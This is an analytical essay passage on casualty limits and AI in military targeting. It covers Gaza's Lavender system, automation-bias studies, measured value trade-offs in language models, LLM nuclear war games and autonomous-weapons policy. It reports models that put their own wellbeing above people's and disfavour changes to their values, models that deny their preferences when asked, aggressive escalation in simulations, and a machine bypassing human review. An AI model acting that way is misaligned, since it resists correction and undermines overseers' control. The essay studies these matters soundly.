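The best-documented use of numerical limits on civilian deaths with machine-generated targets was in Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Most of the detail comes from anonymous Israeli soldiers and officials, and the army disputes important parts of it.

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes an AI system, also called Lavender, that marks people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Common Dreams, the investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. *Lavender* also reports that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists without requiring a thorough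 check. Two of the officers said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter the system marked.

An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) summarises both sides of the dispute over human control. The army confirmed that intelligence officers use AI but said its output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. +972's sources said that some reviews took as little as 20 seconds and that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The army has also denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

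If the 10 per cent figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, although the army did not strike everyone on the list. Such errors affect both sides of the proportionality test, because a civilian marked as a fighter is left out of the estimate of civilian harm and killing him brings none of the expected military advantage. Any relatives and neighbours killed with him also die for no military advantage, even though their number is within the cut-off.

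Democracy Now! reports Abraham's account of another system, called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked people on the list so that the army could strike them at home with their families. If a fighter is easier to find at home, the standard assignment formula would favour striking him there, because the chance of killing him is higher and the formula does not count harm to his family. The example shows how a model that leaves out civilians can lead to attacks when they are in most danger, though it does not show that the army used such a formula.

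The New York Times interviewed more than 100 Israeli soldiers and officials for its December 2024 investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024). It found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024), this authority covered a wide range of military targets. These targets included rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours.

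The Times investigation also criticised the estimates that officers compared with this limit. Reuters repeats the newspaper's finding that the army used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. According to the Times, the model relied mainly on mobile phone use across a neighbourhood rather than surveillance of the building. If half the people in a neighbourhood have left but one building is full of families who fled from elsewhere, such a model could produce a low estimate for that building.

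Kingsley and his colleagues report that an order of 8 October also limited the total, allowing strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Military officials described this as a precaution to limit the number of strikes, while a legal scholar warned that officers might treat it as a quota. The army removed the daily limit after two days but kept the limits on individual strikes, which alone restricted the total only very weakly. If the army had struck all 37,000 people separately, a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike would have allowed 740,000 deaths, about a third of Gaza's population.

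Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports that the military denied the allegations in the Times. The Times reports that the army acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after 7 October but said it had continued to act lawfully. The army's critics and defenders therefore agree that the rules changed but disagree about the effects and legality of the change. According to the Times, in November 2023 the army halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat.

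Some evidence about the effects comes from outside the army. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites the group's own data, which the Times used, on 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, all in October 2023 according to the Times. These figures support the claim that strikes with heavy losses were common, but they do not show how many of the deaths the army had forecast or which targets came from Lavender.

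A limit of 20 civilian deaths does not by itself settle whether a particular strike was proportionate. An officer could treat the limit as the point at which to ask a superior, and still reject a strike expected to kill five civilians because the military gain was too small. But if officers treated it as permission to kill up to 20 civilians for any junior fighter, they were not applying the rule in Article 51. A fighter about to launch a rocket and one asleep at home may have the same rank and the same limit, but the military advantage of killing them immediately is very different.

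In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that in May an Israeli intelligence database had listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. By then Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. If the list was complete, about 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The share would be lower if Israel had not identified many of the fighters who died. The army said the reported figures were incorrect. The database does not record how many of the deaths came from strikes within the limits, so it cannot show whether officers broke them, and a civilian share this high would have been possible even if they never did.

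## When the model's answer is carried out automatically

In 1950 Air Force officers could read RAND's recommendation, object to it and keep buying jets. That check disappears when a machine acts on an answer as soon as it calculates it. Someone has to program the trade-off between deaths and everything else before the first decision, because nobody will see the result in time to correct it. A commander who cannot choose between fleets B and C can ask for more information or postpone the decision, but a program needs a rule for such cases in advance, even if the rule is only to take the first option on the list.

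Automation also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 100 officers each decide on ten strikes, and each officer has an independent one-in-ten chance of misreading the rules and getting all ten wrong. On average, 100 of the 1,000 strikes will be wrong, and the officers who read the rules correctly may notice. If a single program decides all 1,000 strikes and has the same one-in-ten chance of containing the mistake, the average is still 100, but there is a one-in-ten chance that every strike is wrong and a nine-in-ten chance that none are.

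When a program carries out the model's answers automatically, the harm from an error depends on how long the error lasts. A program that carries out r strikes an hour, with a share e of them wrong, makes r × e × t wrong strikes in the t hours before someone stops it. If it works ten times faster, people have to find the error ten times sooner to keep the harm the same. But one correction to the program fixes every later decision, whereas an army has to retrain its officers to correct a misunderstanding among them.

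Armed forces still generally put a person between the program's answer and the strike, but that person may have less time and fewer colleagues than before. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the Maven Smart System, American software that helps identify targets. Twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days.

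In 2003, two accidents with the Patriot air defence missile killed three people, even though human operators were present. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, and the units routinely relied on the automatic settings.

### Whether a reviewer can catch the error

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions for a human overseer. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews the overall results. Approving each decision offers the most protection but takes the most time. Suppose a program generates 100 strike proposals in a ten-hour shift and checking one properly takes half an hour. One officer can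 check 20 properly or spend six minutes on each.

Even with enough time, reviewers can trust a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both political scientists, looked for both tendencies in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to answer.

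In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, so participants probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

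Switching is a mistake only if the advice is less reliable than the person's own answer. On average, participants got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take the advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who defers too much.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures apparently include rounds in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the paper's statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2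 per cent for the public.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, while the public made almost no distinction. The paper suggests that the cadets' training may explain these differences. But the cadets were volunteers, the two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores.

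The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust far more common than overtrust. That figure looks inflated. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in about 258 of them, yet the paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice. In most of those 229 rounds, the cadets probably already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

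Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They expressed more trust in AI for strategic decisions when it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. But officers may act differently under pressure than they say they would in a survey. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed with them, even though it did so at random.

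Making the system more accurate does not necessarily prevent automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 900 sound proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Reviewers can also come to follow a system less over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back to their earlier habits.

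In all of the military experiments, participants had to identify something, and each answer was right or wrong. An officer who reviews a strike for proportionality has no correct answer to check the proposal against. If the software allows too many civilian deaths for each unit of military advantage, a single proposal may not look unusual, and the fault may be visible only to someone who reviews hundreds of strikes together.

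### Exchange ratios that nobody wrote down

If people cannot agree on an exchange ratio between lives and other goods, a developer might hope that a machine could learn one. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing, including a great deal about what people value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the values that 23 such models had acquired.

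They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly showed a model two outcomes and told it to answer only "A" or "B", then swapped the order to cancel any habit of choosing the first option. Next they gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. In this fit, the chance that the model prefers x to y is:

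P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a gap in value into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by as much as the square root in the formula, it picks the one with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x.

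To find exchange ratios, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number N of each good, such as lives in a given country, and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to its value. The exchange ratio is the ratio between the numbers of two goods that have equal value. If lives in two countries have the same a, the ratio is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. When a is 1, for example, a difference of 2.3 gives a ratio of about ten to one.

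By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny preferring one country's people over another's when asked directly.

Those ratios depend heavily on the method. The fit relies on how consistently a model chooses, which may not show how much the choice matters. Someone might always take $11 over $10, for example, even though the difference is trivial. The curve also gives the step from one life to ten the same value as the step from 1,000 to 10,000, so it would be a poor guide for a war plan even if every country had the same ratio. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted value only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

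In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made their choices with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across more than 1.2 million choices, including some about preferences between countries, the task affected the results far more than rewording did. The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, but the median exchange ratio changed by a factor of 2.47.

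A change of that size could easily alter a decision. If a model implied a price of $3m per death when writing one kind of text and $7.4m, or 2.47 times as much, when writing another, the best choice would change from fleet B to fleet C. But a ratio of ten to one divided by 2.47 is still about four to one. The retest therefore gives more reason to doubt the size of GPT-4o's apparent preference than its direction, although it did not include GPT-4o.

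The effect of rewording alone varies between models and tests. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred willingness to pay from models' choices between hotel rooms. Rephrasing the questions barely changed the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed them more for GPT-4o, and made some of the values for Llama 3.3 70B negative, as if the model would pay to avoid a view. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found much steadier behaviour. Across five rewordings, value-based decisions in realistic scenarios varied by only 2.5 per cent and answers to a values questionnaire by 9.3 per cent. A military buyer would therefore have to test a model on its intended task, because a reassuring result from a neutral questionnaire may not carry over.

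Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's values to match those of a citizens' assembly, which they simulated using profiles from US census data. This reduced political bias in their test. For a targeting system, however, such an assembly would leave out the people most likely to be killed, since few people who live near the US military's targets appear in the US census.

### Language models in war games

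War games test more directly how language models behave when lives are at stake. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from total surrender to all-out nuclear war.

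Over 329 turns, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred but were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

Deadlines made a large difference to the results. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. Each model played only 12 of these games, so the exact rates mean little, but the reversal resembles the effect of changing the writing task. A model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline may behave quite differently when it has one.

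Part of the aggression may have come from the rules, since every game had a winner and a model that refused to yield may have been playing to win. The games also had no human players, and people might have escalated too. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By his account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

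### Who should settle questions of value

Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on optimisation, argues in *The Irrational Decision* (2026) that people should settle questions of value themselves. According to Kun's (2026) review, Recht thinks optimisation suits problems that people can express mathematically and for which they agree that a mathematically rational answer is good enough. He thinks other problems call for moral values and a less exact kind of expertise, and that people should keep the power to change rules that no longer serve them.

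In BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Recht describes a calculation of the cheapest adequate diet, which produced flour, navy beans, cabbage and evaporated milk. He says that nobody would call this a diet, and that it is very hard to write down all the rules and nuances one wants to capture. The same difficulty produced the stripped version of fleet A. The diet did no harm because people could read the answer and eat something else, but automation removes that check.

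However, human judgement also has serious faults, as the US Army's apparent undervaluing of infantrymen in the Second World War suggests. An objective function would at least have applied one exchange ratio to infantry and armoured units, and a critic could have read it. Hirshleifer found the mistakes in the bomber study soon after it appeared because Paxson's team had written down what it held fixed and what it counted, whereas he could not have checked a general's intuition in this way.

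This is a good argument for a written objective, but it does not apply to a language model, because researchers can only infer its exchange ratios from thousands of answers. Consistency is also not an advantage when a program applies the same wrong value every time.

Kun objects that almost all the cases Recht criticises are policy decisions in which computers play at most an incidental part. The bomber study supports Kun's objection, since people chose its assumptions. Recht could accept this and still say that people should make such choices openly.

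His view even allows some automation, if people first settle the exchange ratio and a program then applies it. The hard cases are those nobody foresaw. An officer who learns that displaced families have moved into a barracks can see that this matters, even if no rule mentions it. A program will take it into account only if someone has supplied the information and designed the program to use it.

### Limits, menus and a machine that asks

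The simplest safeguard is a hard limit, such as a casualty cut-off. Putting the limit in a separate program that blocks any action exceeding it is safer, because AI agents often break rules that do not count towards their score. But the limit is only as good as the forecast of deaths, and errors in that forecast become more dangerous when the software searches a wide range of options.

Suppose there are 50 ways to attack a target, each of which would kill about ten civilians, and the cut-off is five. Each forecast has a one in 20 chance of being wrongly below five, independently of the others. An officer who considers one attack has a 5 per cent chance of approving it by mistake, while a program that searches all 50 has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes.

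A hard limit also needs a default action for when no option meets it. Holding fire is an obvious choice for a planned strike, but a worse one for a ship's defences against an incoming missile, because doing nothing may kill the crew.

Another safeguard is to report several objectives and let a person choose, as Kent's team did for McNamara. This leaves the exchange ratio to a person but takes time that an officer with 100 proposals in a shift doesn't have. The list of options also gets longer as objectives are added. Out of 1,000 options whose scores on each objective are unrelated, about seven are on the efficient frontier with two objectives and about 76 with four. If the software shortens the list or recommends one option, the officer is again reviewing a machine's advice.

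Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the theorem on incomplete objectives, have proposed a different kind of machine, one that is uncertain about what people want and treats a person's decisions as evidence. With two colleagues, they analysed a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let u be the value of an action to a person, which the person knows and the machine does not. Acting at once is worth E[u], the average of u over the machine's uncertainty, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the machine asks first, the person allows the action only when u is positive, so asking is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Asking is therefore never worth less than acting at once or doing nothing, and the machine has no reason to bypass the person.

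The result depends on the person's judgement. Suppose a strike is worth 10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. The machine estimates that it is right with probability p, more than a half, and the person judges correctly with probability r. On average, acting at once is worth 10 × (2p − 1) and asking the person first is worth 10 × (p + r − 1).

| Machine's confidence, p | Reviewer's accuracy, r | Value of acting at once | Value of asking |
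|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 55% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 9 | 8.5 |

Asking is better only if r is greater than p, so a machine has less reason to ask as its confidence rises or the reviewer tires. If the confidence is justified, bypassing the reviewer in the last row does no harm on average. But if such strikes are really right only 70 per cent of the time, acting at once is worth 4 and asking is worth 6, so the machine would skip the review when it is most needed. A designer could require the machine to ask every time, but that is a hard limit that no longer relies on the machine's uncertainty.

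A machine that defers to an officer also acts on the officer's values, which may give too little weight to civilians. Today's language models work differently from the machine in the proof. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less favourable to future changes to their values, though they caution that this does not show models actively resisting such changes.

The remaining option is to refuse to automate some decisions. This keeps human judgement, including its errors. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A navy could, for example, automate its defence against missiles, where a delay of seconds may be fatal and few civilians are likely to be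 nearby, and still require people to choose targets in towns. The navy would be under pressure to relax that rule if an enemy's automated forces were faster, which is one reason many governments want an international agreement.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Other governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Lushenko notes little international consensus on either term or on how to measure it.

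The policy also has a gap in practice. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the department's process for buying software by applying it to an imaginary AI targeting program. It found extensive general guidance on responsible AI, but no document dedicated to human oversight and no fixed step at which officials must verify, before development goes ahead, that the software makes such oversight technically possible.

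International talks have not yet produced binding rules. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest.

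In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries at the Geneva conference wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.
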